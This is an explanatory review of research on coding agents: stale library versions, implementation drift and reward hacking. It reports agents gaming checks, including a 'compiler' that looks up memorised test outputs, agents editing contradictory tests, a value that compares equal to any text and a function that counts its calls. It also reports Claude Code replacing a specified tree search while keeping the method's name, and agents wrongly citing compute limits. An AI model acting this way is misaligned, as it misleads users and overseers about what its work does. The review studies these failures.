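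All of these results come from models that had no tools and could not reason at length before answering. The researchers repeated the PyTorch tests with reasoning turned on for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.6. All three improved, but the gap between stable and evolving functions still widened at about the same rate. Stating the version now raised scores on evolving functions slightly, by 1.7 to 2.8 points.

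In another test, Sonnet 4.6 could also search the web, but it never did so for any of the 16,444 PyTorch calls it was given to complete, each with the version stated. The prompt asked only for the missing code, which may have discouraged it from searching. Even so, the result shows that a model with access to current information may not look for it.

These results are harder to apply to coding agents, which can run their code. Cipollone and colleagues argue that even an agent writes hundreds of calls in one pass, and looks something up only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. Their argument is convincing for outdated calls that still run, because those give the agent no reason to check. But when a function no longer exists, the agent gets an error and has a chance to fix the call. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about the mistakes in an agent's first draft than about those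 that remain when it finishes.

It also doesn't test the kind of choice that went wrong in the Hanabi attempt. Its models knew which library to use and only had to remember what was in it, whereas the Hanabi agent rejected a library that its instructions named.

### Which versions models choose

Wang and colleagues studied which library versions models choose on their own. They gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow, covering 267 Python libraries. The prompts asked for version numbers but didn't specify which ones to use. In one set of runs, the models wrote the version in a comment beside each import. In the other, they wrote a requirements.txt file, which lists the packages a program needs so that an installer can fetch them.

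In the comments, models consistently chose old library versions. The median release date of each model's chosen versions was 9 to 31 months before its knowledge cutoff, with GPT-5.4 at about 16 months.

The exact range of lags is uncertain. Kimi-K2.5 had the shortest lag and Qwen3.5-397B the longest, but their developers don't publish knowledge cutoffs, so Wang and colleagues asked the models for them. Models can get their own cutoffs wrong. The test questions may also have affected the results, because three quarters of them dated from 2020 to 2022 and older questions may lead models to use older libraries.

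The models also tended to agree on particular versions. For requests, a library for retrieving web pages, 75% of the version numbers were 2.31.0, although the library has had more than 50 releases. For NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3. Models from different companies shared many of these preferences, and their answers followed their knowledge cutoffs less closely than you'd expect if they had simply lacked recent information. Wang and colleagues suggest that an older version has had more time to spread through documentation and other people's requirements files. Cipollone and colleagues give much the same explanation for function calls.

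Wang and colleagues couldn't match the version to a published release in 2,998 (11%) of 26,691 uses of a library. Most of these versions were made up but followed the library's usual numbering. For example, several models specified version 4.8.0 of opencv-python, an image-processing library whose real version numbers have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74. Eight of the ten models also specified some versions released after their knowledge cutoffs, probably by continuing the pattern of earlier numbers.

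The models behaved differently when they wrote a requirements.txt file. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of libraries in the comments, but for only 6% in the file. When a version is missing, an installer normally installs the latest compatible release. For these libraries, Wang and colleagues used the latest release available in February 2026.

Using the requirements files worked better than relying on the models' choices. The researchers installed the libraries for each answer and ran a type checker, a program that looks for problems such as missing functions without running the code. Between 20% and 63% of answers passed with the versions from the comments, compared with 45% to 67% with the requirements files. GPT-5.4 did equally well both ways, and the other nine models did better with the files.

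Part of this difference comes from the format. MiniMax-M2.5, the model with the lowest pass rate, wrote invalid Python in 337 of its answers when it had to put versions in comments. The test is also strict because a single warning from the type checker counts as a failure. But the most common problem for every model was libraries that wouldn't install, often because the chosen versions required conflicting versions of another package. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues traced the installation failures to the chosen versions, not the generated code.

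### Getting the environment to work

A remembered library version can also be incompatible with the installed version of Python. Wang and colleagues ran their tests in Python 3.12, which no longer includes distutils, a module that many older packages use during installation. Its absence caused between 8 and 134 failures per model. When they tried other Python versions, the models' choices worked best with those in the middle of the range. With more recent versions, some models' pass rates dropped by more than 50 percentage points.

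Problems like this are especially hard to fix in an unmaintained package, because nobody will release a corrected version. An agent then has to install an older Python, repair the package or find a replacement. Trehan and Chopra don't describe the installation errors in the Hanabi attempt, so those errors may have had a different cause. They do cite two 2025 benchmarks, SetupBench and EnvBench, as evidence that other researchers had found similar errors when agents set up libraries and environments.

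The right information is often already on the machine, because an installed library's source code contains the exact functions and parameters for that version. Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, built a system called CrossCoder that uses this source code. It reads the project's configuration files to find which library versions the project uses, then maps the functions in both the project and its libraries. Before the model writes any code, CrossCoder gives it the relevant parts of that map.

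To test this, the researchers prepared two environments for each of 316 programming tasks, one with older libraries and one with newer ones. The tasks involve 13 libraries whose changes break existing code. The researchers ran the generated programs instead of comparing function names, so a program could pass with a different function if it did the job, and would fail with a familiar call if the call's behaviour had changed.

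Le-Anh and colleagues compared CrossCoder with a model that saw only the task, one that also saw the library's name and version, and one that received the official documentation for that version when it was available. They report that CrossCoder handled version changes better than the model given documentation. Reading the installed code is also practical for small research libraries, which may have little or no documentation.

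This wouldn't have been enough for the Hanabi agent. An agent can learn from source code how to call a library that someone has already selected, but not that the library is unmaintained or that the researchers want a different one. The Hanabi agent had been told that the researchers wanted a different library, and it went back to the old one anyway.

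## Drifting from the specified method

If an agent replaces the specified method, the program may run without errors and produce results for a different experiment, whereas a wrong library often stops the program with an error. Something like this happened in the two world-model projects, WM-1 and WM-2, which both produced results without testing their ideas.

Trehan and Chopra define implementation drift as an agent's systematic deviation from the research specification toward simpler, more familiar solutions when it meets technical complexity or execution barriers. The agent simplifies the design step by step and abandons the core innovation, ending up with working code that only superficially resembles the planned method.

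### Drift and other departures from a paper

Suppose an agent is implementing a paper's planner, which searches ten moves ahead before it acts, and the search is slow. The agent has drifted from the specified method if it replaces the search with a network that picks a move directly and still presents the result as the paper's planner.

An agent that writes the search but adds up the rewards incorrectly has introduced an ordinary bug. *PRBench* (2026), which tests agents on reproducing physics papers, describes agents that nominally follow the scientific procedure but make decisive conceptual, numerical or architectural mistakes. The results can be as wrong as with drift, but the agent is still trying to implement the specified method, so debugging brings the code closer to the paper.

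The paper may also leave something out, such as how the planner chooses between two equally good moves. Any programmer would then have to choose, and a sensible choice isn't drift, even if the original researchers did something else. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the original data and a description of the methods from 48 social-science papers. They traced some of the differences between the agents' results and the published ones to agent errors and others to gaps in the papers, which can't be told apart from the numbers alone.

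An agent can also simplify the method and admit it, for example by searching three moves ahead and reporting that ten took too long. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a workflow that requires agents to disclose such changes. Before running anything, the agent lists each claim it has to reproduce, the part of the method it must use and how it will judge the output. If it lacks the data, computing power or details it needs, it can't mark that claim as matched and has to record the reason, so readers know the claim hasn't been tested.

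Running a small trial first is good practice, but it becomes a problem when the agent never returns to full scale. Trehan and Chopra told their agent to test its code at several scales before running the full experiment, but in long tasks the agent sometimes chose to run in a "sample" or "test" mode, which led to failures later in the pipeline. The prototypes from the Hanabi attempt may be another example.

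A trial run is a weak predictor of whether the full experiment will succeed. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) had four agents try to reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine learning papers. The agents did small trial runs in 45 of the 73 successful attempts, but also in 148 of 299 failed ones.

In *Vero* (2026), agents write programs along with mathematical proofs that the programs are correct. One task has a 409-line reference program for the Hungarian algorithm, an efficient way to match workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, but agents could choose their own implementation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both replaced it with a 164-line program that tries every possible matching and picks the cheapest. This is easier to prove correct but impractical for large problems, since 20 workers and 20 jobs allow about 2.4 quintillion matchings. The substitution isn't drift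 because the task allowed it, but it would be if a researcher had asked for the Hungarian algorithm in order to study it.

Agents sometimes simplify a method even when their program isn't failing. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a test on astrophysics papers, reports that agents intentionally implemented simplified or fallback versions of the core method although they had the complete procedure. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider an option that meets a requirement, then choose one that doesn't, accepting it as good enough based on assumptions the task doesn't support. One agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, did this before writing any code. Trehan and Chopra's definition ties drift to difficulties during the work, so it covers only part of the problem.

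### WM-1: a tree search becomes an actor-critic method

WM-1 combined two existing methods for planning with a world model. The first, Differentiable Tree Search, branches out from the current situation into possible actions, using the world model to predict where each one leads. "Differentiable" means training can trace an error in the final decision back through the whole search and adjust the world model as well as the planner. The method assumes every action has a single outcome.

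The second method, STORM, learns a stochastic world model, which can represent several possible outcomes of the same action. But researchers usually train such a model separately from the planner, so it doesn't learn which predictions matter most for decisions. WM-1 was supposed to put a stochastic model inside the tree search and train the two together.

The idea file gives the example of an agent crossing slippery ice beside a pit. A planner that averages over outcomes might rate the path along the edge as safe. The new method would account for the small chance of slipping into the pit and choose a longer path farther away.

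A researcher who had worked on one of the source papers thought this was a real gap in the field but warned that the experiment would need a lot of compute and be hard to debug. The planning modules never addressed the warning and recommended running the experiment within six hours on one GPU, which Trehan and Chopra consider computationally infeasible.

Claude Code then ran into a series of problems:

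1. The world model's parts didn't fit together. Claude Code had used what it called "simplified logic" to update the model's internal state during the search. The logic was mathematically wrong and produced matrices with incompatible shapes.
2. The planner could only handle one situation at a time, but the training loop gave it a batch of them. This caused an indexing error and also multiplied the amount of work by the size of the batch.
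3. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of its steps, and the runs hit Modal's time limits.
4. Claude Code rewrote the training script as an actor-critic method. In this common approach, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. It needs no tree search.
5. The new program kept the old name, Stochastic-DTS, where DTS stands for Differentiable Tree Search.

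Claude Code wrote that the new version preserved the project's core idea of joint optimisation "while being vastly more efficient". This is partly true, because the program still trained some parts together. But the project was about joint training through a tree search, which the new version no longer included.

The module that evaluated experiments detected the change. Its report called the name a "misnomer" because the planner was now simpler, and recommended documenting the change openly. It also described the switch as pragmatic and technically sound, which may be fair for building a working planner but not for testing the one originally specified.

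In WM-1, Claude Code recorded the new strategy in plain words, so it didn't conceal the change. But someone who saw only the results, which were labeled Stochastic-DTS, would have thought they came from a tree search.

Claude Code was also right that something had to change. At less than 1% an hour, the full training run would have taken more than 100 hours. But part of the slowness was a programming problem in how the planner handled batches, and Claude Code could have rewritten it to process many situations at once. It could also have reduced the search depth, which the plan had set to 50,000 for no good scientific reason, or saved its progress and resumed after each time limit. These changes would have kept the tree search. If training was still too slow, the agent could have reported that the experiment was infeasible.

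WM-1 also failed because of how it was tested. The test environment was FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent has to cross ice without falling into holes. Both the new program and the baseline avoided the holes almost every time, so the test could not have shown an advantage for either. The experiment also used only one random seed. Implementing the tree search as specified would not have fixed either problem.

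### WM-2: drift mixed with ordinary bugs

The goal of WM-2 was to change how Dreamer learns its world model. Dreamer compresses each image from the environment into a compact representation. A decoder then rebuilds the image from that representation, and training reduces the pixel difference between the two images. Dreamer also trains an actor and a critic on sequences that the world model generates.

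Matching pixels can waste effort on visual details that don't matter. WM-2 would instead pass both images through CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, and reduce the difference between CLIP's internal representations of them. In the idea file's example of a robot performing a graceful pirouette, a model trained on pixels may learn that the robot is turning but miss whether the movement is graceful. One of the researchers consulted had already tried such losses and found that they can miss fine details needed for control.

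To test the idea, the agent needed a working Dreamer baseline, and its version had several faults.

| What went wrong | Effect | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| The plan called for training on a fixed set of images from random actions, but Dreamer has to collect new experience as it learns | The agent couldn't explore or learn how its actions affected rewards | Mistake in the plan |
| The agent rewrote the baseline in PyTorch | The new code introduced incompatibilities | Preference for a familiar library |
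| The decoder produced images of 31×31 and then 79×79 pixels, when it needed 64×64 | The images had the wrong shape | Bug, which the agent fixed |
| The program passed zeros in place of the real rewards | The critic had nothing to learn from | Bug, probably a leftover placeholder |
| A .detach() call blocked the training signal from the new loss | The decoder couldn't learn from CLIP | Bug, unless the agent added it to avoid an error |

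The zero rewards were hard to notice because the world model still got better at representing images, which doesn't require rewards. But the critic learns to predict future reward, so with only zeros to learn from, it couldn't give the actor useful guidance. The actor's training became unstable, the plots showed zeros and the evaluation scores were meaningless.

The .detach() call disabled the one thing that was new about the project. During training, a program works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. If θ stands for the decoder's parameters, x for the image it rebuilds, e for CLIP's representation of that image and L for the loss, the chain rule gives

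∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂e × ∂e/∂x × ∂x/∂θ

In PyTorch, .detach() makes the program treat a value as a constant. Applying it anywhere along this path stops the new loss from changing θ. The program still calculates the loss and can print it, so nothing looks obviously wrong.

Trehan and Chopra don't explain why the call was there. It may have been an honest mistake. The idea required a frozen version of CLIP, whose parameters don't change, and a programmer might use .detach() to freeze it without realising that the training signal still has to pass through CLIP to reach the decoder. If the agent instead added the call to get rid of an error, giving up the new loss in the process, that would count as drift.

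The baseline was 95% below published results. The evaluation module rated the implementation's fidelity as low and reported that the experiment hadn't met the conditions for a valid test.

Trehan and Chopra present WM-2 as a case in which one error in the baseline led to a series of simplifications. But most of the faults they describe are bugs or planning mistakes, and they don't say which parts of the method the agent simplified. Changing how the decoder enlarged its images, for example, was a reasonable way to get the required size. WM-1 is much stronger evidence of drift because the agent said it was switching to another method and explained why.

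### Why slow programs lead to simpler methods

Trehan and Chopra saw drift most clearly in long-running tasks such as training loops. The coding agent often timed out and then treated the long running time as an error to fix with a different implementation.

This is an easy mistake for an agent to make. If a program reaches a time limit, the agent gets a message that it didn't finish, much as it would after a crash. The easiest fix is then to switch to a simpler method, which has fewer parts that can fail, runs faster, and probably appeared often in the model's training data. The switch also seems to work, because the timeout goes away and nothing in the program's output shows that the original method is missing.

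This explanation fits WM-1 well, but it is based on a few observed runs. Trehan and Chopra also saw drift when time wasn't the issue, for example when the agent had to rewrite a baseline.

Other studies have found agents misjudging the cause of a failure or giving up on long jobs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined command-line coding agents and found that repeated attempts to fix the wrong cause made up 39% of all wasted execution. It recommends that agents confirm the cause before continuing a repair. In WM-1, timing the planner on one situation and then on a batch would have shown where much of the time was going.

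*InnovatorBench* (2025) describes an agent that stopped a training run of about ten hours to look for a more efficient approach, although it knew it had roughly 21 hours left, and its final result was worse for it. In *ReplicationBench*, agents often submitted their work early and wrongly cited a lack of computing power as the reason.

Computing time was also rarely what held back the agents in *RECLAIM*. Their failed attempts used an average of 29% of the time available. In the 48 attempts with the largest budget, 96 hours on a high-end graphics processor, they used only 6.2% of it and reproduced one result. The agents may have stopped for many reasons, so the unused time doesn't prove that they gave up too early. The results also don't cover Claude, GPT or Gemini models, which Salunkhe and colleagues left out because of their cost.

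#### Time management in ResearchGym

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) looked more closely at how agents use their time. It removed the new method from the code of five papers from 2025 conferences, leaving the data, baselines and scoring program. The agent had to invent its own method and try to beat the baselines. Most runs therefore had no specified method to drift from, but they lasted 12 to 24 hours, which was enough to reveal problems with long jobs.

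An agent running on GPT-5 beat the strongest baseline in only one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the subtasks on average. Its results mostly stopped improving after about nine hours. When the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 more for model use, the agent spent most of the extra time on retries.

The agent was also tested with a tool for running several jobs at once. In a reinforcement learning task, it started three training jobs, saw their logs were empty and concluded the jobs had failed. It cancelled all three after 52 minutes, and the final score was zero for every random seed.

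Claude Code, running on Opus 4.5, made the opposite mistake. In one task, its training run crashed, and the log stopped updating at 12:57. The agent checked the log at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13 and noticed that the timestamp hadn't changed, but suggested that the output was waiting in a buffer.

An agent may mistake a slow job for a failed one, or the reverse. Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute this to agents checking surface signs, such as whether the processor is busy, instead of tracking actual progress. A count of completed training steps would often show whether the job was still running properly. In WM-1, however, Claude Code had this information but responded to it wrongly.

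*ResearchGym* lists "impatience" as a recurring failure, but uses the word slightly differently, to mean that the agent settles on the first approach that runs and keeps patching it without trying alternatives. This could make drift hard to reverse, since an agent with a working simple version has little reason to return to the specified method. The list also includes poor time management, such as starting a compute-heavy run before checking that the code is correct, or leaving no time for scoring.

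In one set of runs, the researchers gave the agent a short description of the paper's core idea. In the reinforcement learning task, the idea was to use a model to generate artificial experience for training. The agent's plan described this faithfully, but the model never generated anything, and the store of artificial experience was empty at every check. Training continued without it, and the average score was 71, compared with 4,101 for the original method. A bug caused this departure from the method, rather than a decision by the agent to use a simpler one.

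These runs used models from 2025, and newer ones may handle long jobs better. The examples are individual cases, which show how agents lose time but not how often they do.

### The SLUMP benchmark

To find out how common a problem is, researchers need a way to score how closely code follows a method. Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, developed one for a situation that is common in research, where the method takes shape over a long conversation. They wanted to know whether an agent that learns the specification gradually builds the method less faithfully than one that gets it all at the start. They call this loss SLUMP, which stands for faithfulness loss under emergent specification:

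SLUMP = F(code from the full specification) − F(code from the gradual specification)

F can be any measure of faithfulness. A positive result means that revealing the method gradually made the final code less faithful.

The researchers randomly chose 20 machine learning papers from ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a detailed specification of each paper's method and split the specifications into 371 separately checkable components, such as a formula and the module that should receive its output. The model then wrote about 60 coding requests per paper, progressing from a vague idea to the published method.

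The researchers tested two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on every paper under two conditions, for a total of 80 runs. In the gradual condition, the agent received the requests one at a time and never saw the paper. In the single-shot condition, it received the complete paper in one prompt.

"Single-shot" describes only how the agent got the specification. Both agents worked with their usual tools in both conditions, so the benchmark doesn't compare writing code in one pass with writing it iteratively.

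#### How the scores work

A language model inspects the final code and gives each component a score from 0 to 4.

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | No code attempts the component |
| 1 | Wrong | The code attempts it, but the logic contradicts the specification |
| 2 | Simplified | The code implements a weaker or approximate version |
| 3 | Equivalent | The code looks different but does the same job in the system |
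| 4 | Faithful | The code closely matches the specified formula and structure |

The category "simplified" is the closest to drift, but it doesn't show why the agent simplified something. To check the scoring, two people independently rated 120 components without seeing the model's scores. One person's ratings matched the model's exactly for 92% of the components, and the other's for 87%.

The mean component faithfulness, or MCF, is the average of these scores. For N components with scores s₁ to s_N:

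MCF = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

The second measure, the dependency integration ratio (DIR), shows whether the parts of the program are actually connected. A module usually offers functions and classes, called exported symbols, for other code to use. An agent may write a correct module early on, then ignore it when it puts the final program together. The ratio is the share of exported symbols that the final program uses:

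DIR = exported symbols used / all exported symbols

The combined score, IF50, gives each measure half the weight. It divides MCF by 4 so that both halves run from 0 to 1:

IF50 = ½ (MCF / 4) + ½ DIR

Suppose a method has five components, which score 4, 4, 2, 2 and 0. The MCF is their mean, 12 / 5 = 2.4. If the final program uses 3 of 10 exported symbols, the DIR is 0.3. The combined score is ½ × (2.4 / 4) + ½ × 0.3 = 0.45.

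#### What the benchmark found

Both agents built less faithful programs when they received the specification gradually.

| Agent | Specification | MCF | DIR | IF50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Gradual | 2.718 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Claude Code | All at once | 3.031 | 0.303 | 0.530 |
| Codex | Gradual | 3.242 | 0.148 | 0.479 |
| Codex | All at once | 3.245 | 0.289 | 0.550 |

Claude Code did better with the full specification on 16 of the 20 papers and Codex on 14. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003 and p = 0.012).

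But most of the difference comes from how the agents connected their code. The lower DIR accounts for about two thirds of the drop in IF50 for Claude Code, and nearly all of it for Codex, whose components were almost equally faithful either way. A low DIR may mean that the agent left out an important module or wrote the same calculation again elsewhere. A program in which every component scores 4 would get an IF50 of only 0.65 if it used 30% of its exported symbols. MCF is therefore the better guide to whether an agent followed the method.

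The two conditions also differ in how explicitly they state the method. Yan and colleagues found that a competent agent could work out more than 99% of the components from the gradual requests, but the requests stated only about two thirds of the components explicitly. Some of Claude Code's lower faithfulness may therefore come from having to infer details that the full paper spells out, rather than from losing track of them.

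Test results were a poor guide to faithfulness. In the gradual condition, Yan and colleagues found only a weak correlation between IF50 and the share of tests a program passed. The agents wrote these tests themselves, so a test could confirm that a simplified component worked as written without checking that it matched the intended method.

In one case, an agent implementing the paper *DualEquiNet* built a component correctly and later dropped it. The paper proposes a network for large biomolecules that updates three kinds of data in each layer: ordinary numerical features, coordinates and features that encode direction. The requests had made this clear by turn 40 of 97, and the agent wrote a module that performed all three updates. But when it assembled the final model, it bypassed the module, left out the coordinate update and changed how the numerical features were combined. The component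 scored 2. When given the full paper from the start, the same agent kept all three updates and scored 4.

The benchmark scores only the finished code, so although this looks like drift over time, the scores can't show when an agent departed from the method or whether an error or a slow run came first. Yan and colleagues say they don't measure changes during a session. Their results are evidence that agents lose parts of a method in long projects, not that agents abandon a method under pressure, as happened in WM-1.

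Agents that had the full specification from the start also didn't follow it completely. Their average component scores of 3.0 and 3.2 are close to "equivalent", but these averages can hide missing or simplified components.

### Keeping the specification in view with ProjectGuard

Yan and colleagues also built ProjectGuard, a memory layer that works alongside the coding agent without changing its model. It keeps two records outside the conversation. One contains the design decisions made so far and the reasons for them. The other lists the files, classes and functions in the code, and ProjectGuard updates this list from the project's change history.

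Before each request, ProjectGuard uses both records to write the agent a short brief on the design decisions that matter for the task and the existing modules to keep or revise. If the agent's context is running out of room for the next task, ProjectGuard starts a new session with a summary of the project.

With ProjectGuard, Claude Code's average component score in the gradual condition rose from 2.718 to 3.000, compared with 3.031 when it had the full paper. That is 90% of the gap:

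(3.000 − 2.718) / (3.031 − 2.718) ≈ 0.90

The number of fully faithful components rose from 118 to 181 out of 371, and the number of absent or wrong ones fell from 72 to 49.

The 90% applies to MCF averaged over all papers, not to IF50, and results varied a lot between papers. Component scores improved on 13 of the 20 papers, and the median recovery was 35%. Codex had almost no gap in its component scores for ProjectGuard to close, but ProjectGuard did help it reuse more of its earlier code. Yan and colleagues didn't test the parts of ProjectGuard separately or compare it with other memory systems, so it's unclear which parts caused the improvement.

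A memory layer helps most when an agent has lost track of what it was supposed to build. It might have prevented the mistake in the *DualEquiNet* project, where the correct module already existed. It would probably have helped less with WM-1, because Claude Code still remembered the project's aim when it removed the tree search and argued that the new version preserved that aim.

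## Reward hacking: passing the check without doing the task

Reward hacking is behaviour that passes a check, such as a test suite or a benchmark score, without doing the task the check stands for. When Claude Code removed the tree search from WM-1, the program could finish in time, but no test or score favoured the change, so it was not reward hacking by this definition.

Suppose a researcher uses three lists to test a program that is supposed to sort any list of numbers. A program that stores the three sorted lists and prints the matching one will pass every test, but it can't sort any other list. A real sorting program gets the same score, so the researcher can't tell the two apart without reading the code or trying another list.

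### From training to agents at work

The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by giving it a numerical reward and adjusting it to earn more. The reward only approximates what the designers want, so the program may learn to raise it in a way they didn't intend. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions an early example from 1998, when an evolutionary algorithm had to land a simulated aircraft. The algorithm used a force too large for the simulator to store, so the simulator recorded it as zero and gave a perfect score.

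A coding agent usually receives no reward while it works for a user, so the term "reward hacking" fits less exactly. People still use it when an agent treats passing a check as the goal. Some researchers call this behavior in-context reward hacking because it happens while the model is in use, not during training. The version of *ImpossibleBench* submitted to ICLR treats passing the tests as the proxy reward and solving the real issue as the intended goal.

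The looser usage leaves open whether the agent has to know that it isn't doing the task, and whether the check has to be flawed. Researchers disagree on both points, which is partly why they disagree about how common reward hacking is.

### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

One way to measure reward hacking is to give the agent some tests and withhold others. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on 30 programming tasks, ranging in size from a parser for a common data format, with a reference version of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

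The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. The held-out tests combine these features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification already requires these combinations to work, and the reference programs pass both sets of tests.

The reward hacking gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

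Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

The team tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. Each agent worked inside an outer loop that decided which version of the program to improve next. One of these loops was AIDE's tree search, which three of the four researchers had helped develop.

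Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but they did much worse on the held-out tests. Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, whichever loop it used.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. The abstract gives an increase of 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size, or about 8 points per doubling:

28 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 8.4

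The more detailed analysis puts the figure at about 27 points and applies it to the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks whose reference program had under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those with over 25,000. But the length of the reference program is a poor predictor of any single result (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones are easy to divide into parts.

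#### The compiler that memorised its tests

In SpecBench's clearest case of reward hacking, Codex was asked to build a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

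The same search had already produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE discarded it and chose the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

#### What else the gap includes

Deliberate exploits were rare in the programs Zhao and colleagues inspected, and most of the gaps between visible and held-out test scores have a more ordinary cause. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query, and the pieces couldn't share information. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say this wasn't deliberate, but they still count the whole gap as reward hacking.

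That makes the gap a better measure of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality than of how often agents cheat. The held-out tests are harder, so an agent that doesn't cheat but leaves its program unfinished will have a gap too. Weaker models also had larger gaps on average, as you'd expect if much of the gap comes from a lack of skill.

Another compiler shows the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under continuous human supervision in a separate project that didn't use SpecBench's tests, so the model had no chance to exploit them. The compiler still passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of the 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. Its developers had used a test suite made up of valid programs, which couldn't reveal this omission. Zhao and colleagues reasonably see this as optimising for an incomplete check,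 but a human programmer working from the same tests could easily have made the same omission.

Adding more visible tests didn't reliably narrow the gap. Tests that combined features cut it from 35 points to 9 in the database task, but in the C compiler task it rose by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy the larger set.

#### Faster code that doesn't speed up training

SpecBench's appendix describes an earlier study by the same team that is closer to machine learning research. Agents had to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as attention on a graphics processor. The agents could see how fast each kernel ran on its own. The team then put the kernels into full training runs and measured the overall speed.

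In 73.8% of the attempts, the kernel ran faster on its own but either failed or gave no speedup when the researchers used it in training. An agent can get this result by disabling gradients, for example, which saves time but makes the kernel useless for training. It can also tune the kernel for the few input sizes in the visible test.

However, a real improvement to a kernel can have the same result if that kernel accounts for only a small part of the training time. The study counts these cases as reward hacking too, so 73.8% probably overstates how common deliberate exploits are.

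Longer searches made the problem worse. The share of tasks where the agent improved only on the visible test rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Having the agent check its own work for reward hacking whenever its score improved lowered the rate on the kernel tasks from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on a set of algorithm problems the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### A wider gap when agents build other agents

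*SpecBench* gives agents dozens of visible tests per task, but users often provide only a few examples. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. For each new agent, it gave the coding agent a written requirement and two example cases, then tested the finished agent on six held-out cases.

Eleven of the 50 runs that built an agent from scratch ended with scores of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of them had hard-coded the two examples.

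The held-out cases deliberately cover requirements that the examples leave out, so much of this gap may again come from unfinished work. The tasks in which agents improved an existing program give better evidence of overfitting, because their visible and held-out cases come from the same pool. On one of these tasks, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro used keywords to recognise the visible types of task and apply prepared instructions. This raised its visible score by 59.4 points and lowered its held-out score by 15.1.

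Removing the examples is not a good solution, because they evidently help agents do the task even though they also lead agents to fit their work to the visible cases. In a follow-up with three runs per condition, agents building the PDF translator scored zero without examples and averaged 34.3 with two. Using four examples brought no further improvement.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

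To separate cheating from lack of skill, researchers need a test that a skilled and honest programmer would fail. Zhong and colleagues made such tests by changing existing ones to contradict the specification. For example, if the specification requires a function to return 4 for the input 2, the changed test might expect 5. In another version, the tests require both 4 and 5 for the same input.

They did this for 103 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 real software bugs from SWE-bench. They told the agents to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes the tests has therefore broken at least one instruction.

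GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was wrong, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with the same flaw. When the SWE-bench tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%.

Some agents edited the tests, while others found ways to pass them without changing them. In one task, GPT-5 created a value that compared as equal to any text, so it could match two different expected answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted how many times the test had called it and returned a different answer the second time.

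The instructions and the working conditions made a large difference:

| Change | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt on contest problems | GPT-5 | From 92% to 1% |
| Stricter prompt on SWE-bench | GPT-5 | From 66% to 54% |
| Stricter prompt on SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | From 55% to 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help, on SWE-bench | GPT-5 | From 54% to 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help, on SWE-bench | o3 | From 49% to 12% |
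| Several submissions with feedback instead of one, on SWE-bench | Average of all models | From 33% to 38% |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only maintained performance and prevented agents from editing them, but agents could still use the other cheating methods.

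*ImpossibleBench* avoids the main weakness of SpecBench's gap, since lack of skill can't produce a pass. But code that passes isn't always wrong. In one example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found an incorrect test, reversed it and left a comment explaining why. It broke the rule against editing tests, but its code may have followed the specification. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing tests, so their rates may include some of these milder cases.

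More capable models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. In SpecBench, more capable models had smaller gaps. These results don't necessarily conflict, because writing code that satisfies contradictory tests takes some skill, and SpecBench's gap also grows when a model lacks skill. *ImpossibleBench* tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so its cheating rates may not apply to current ones.

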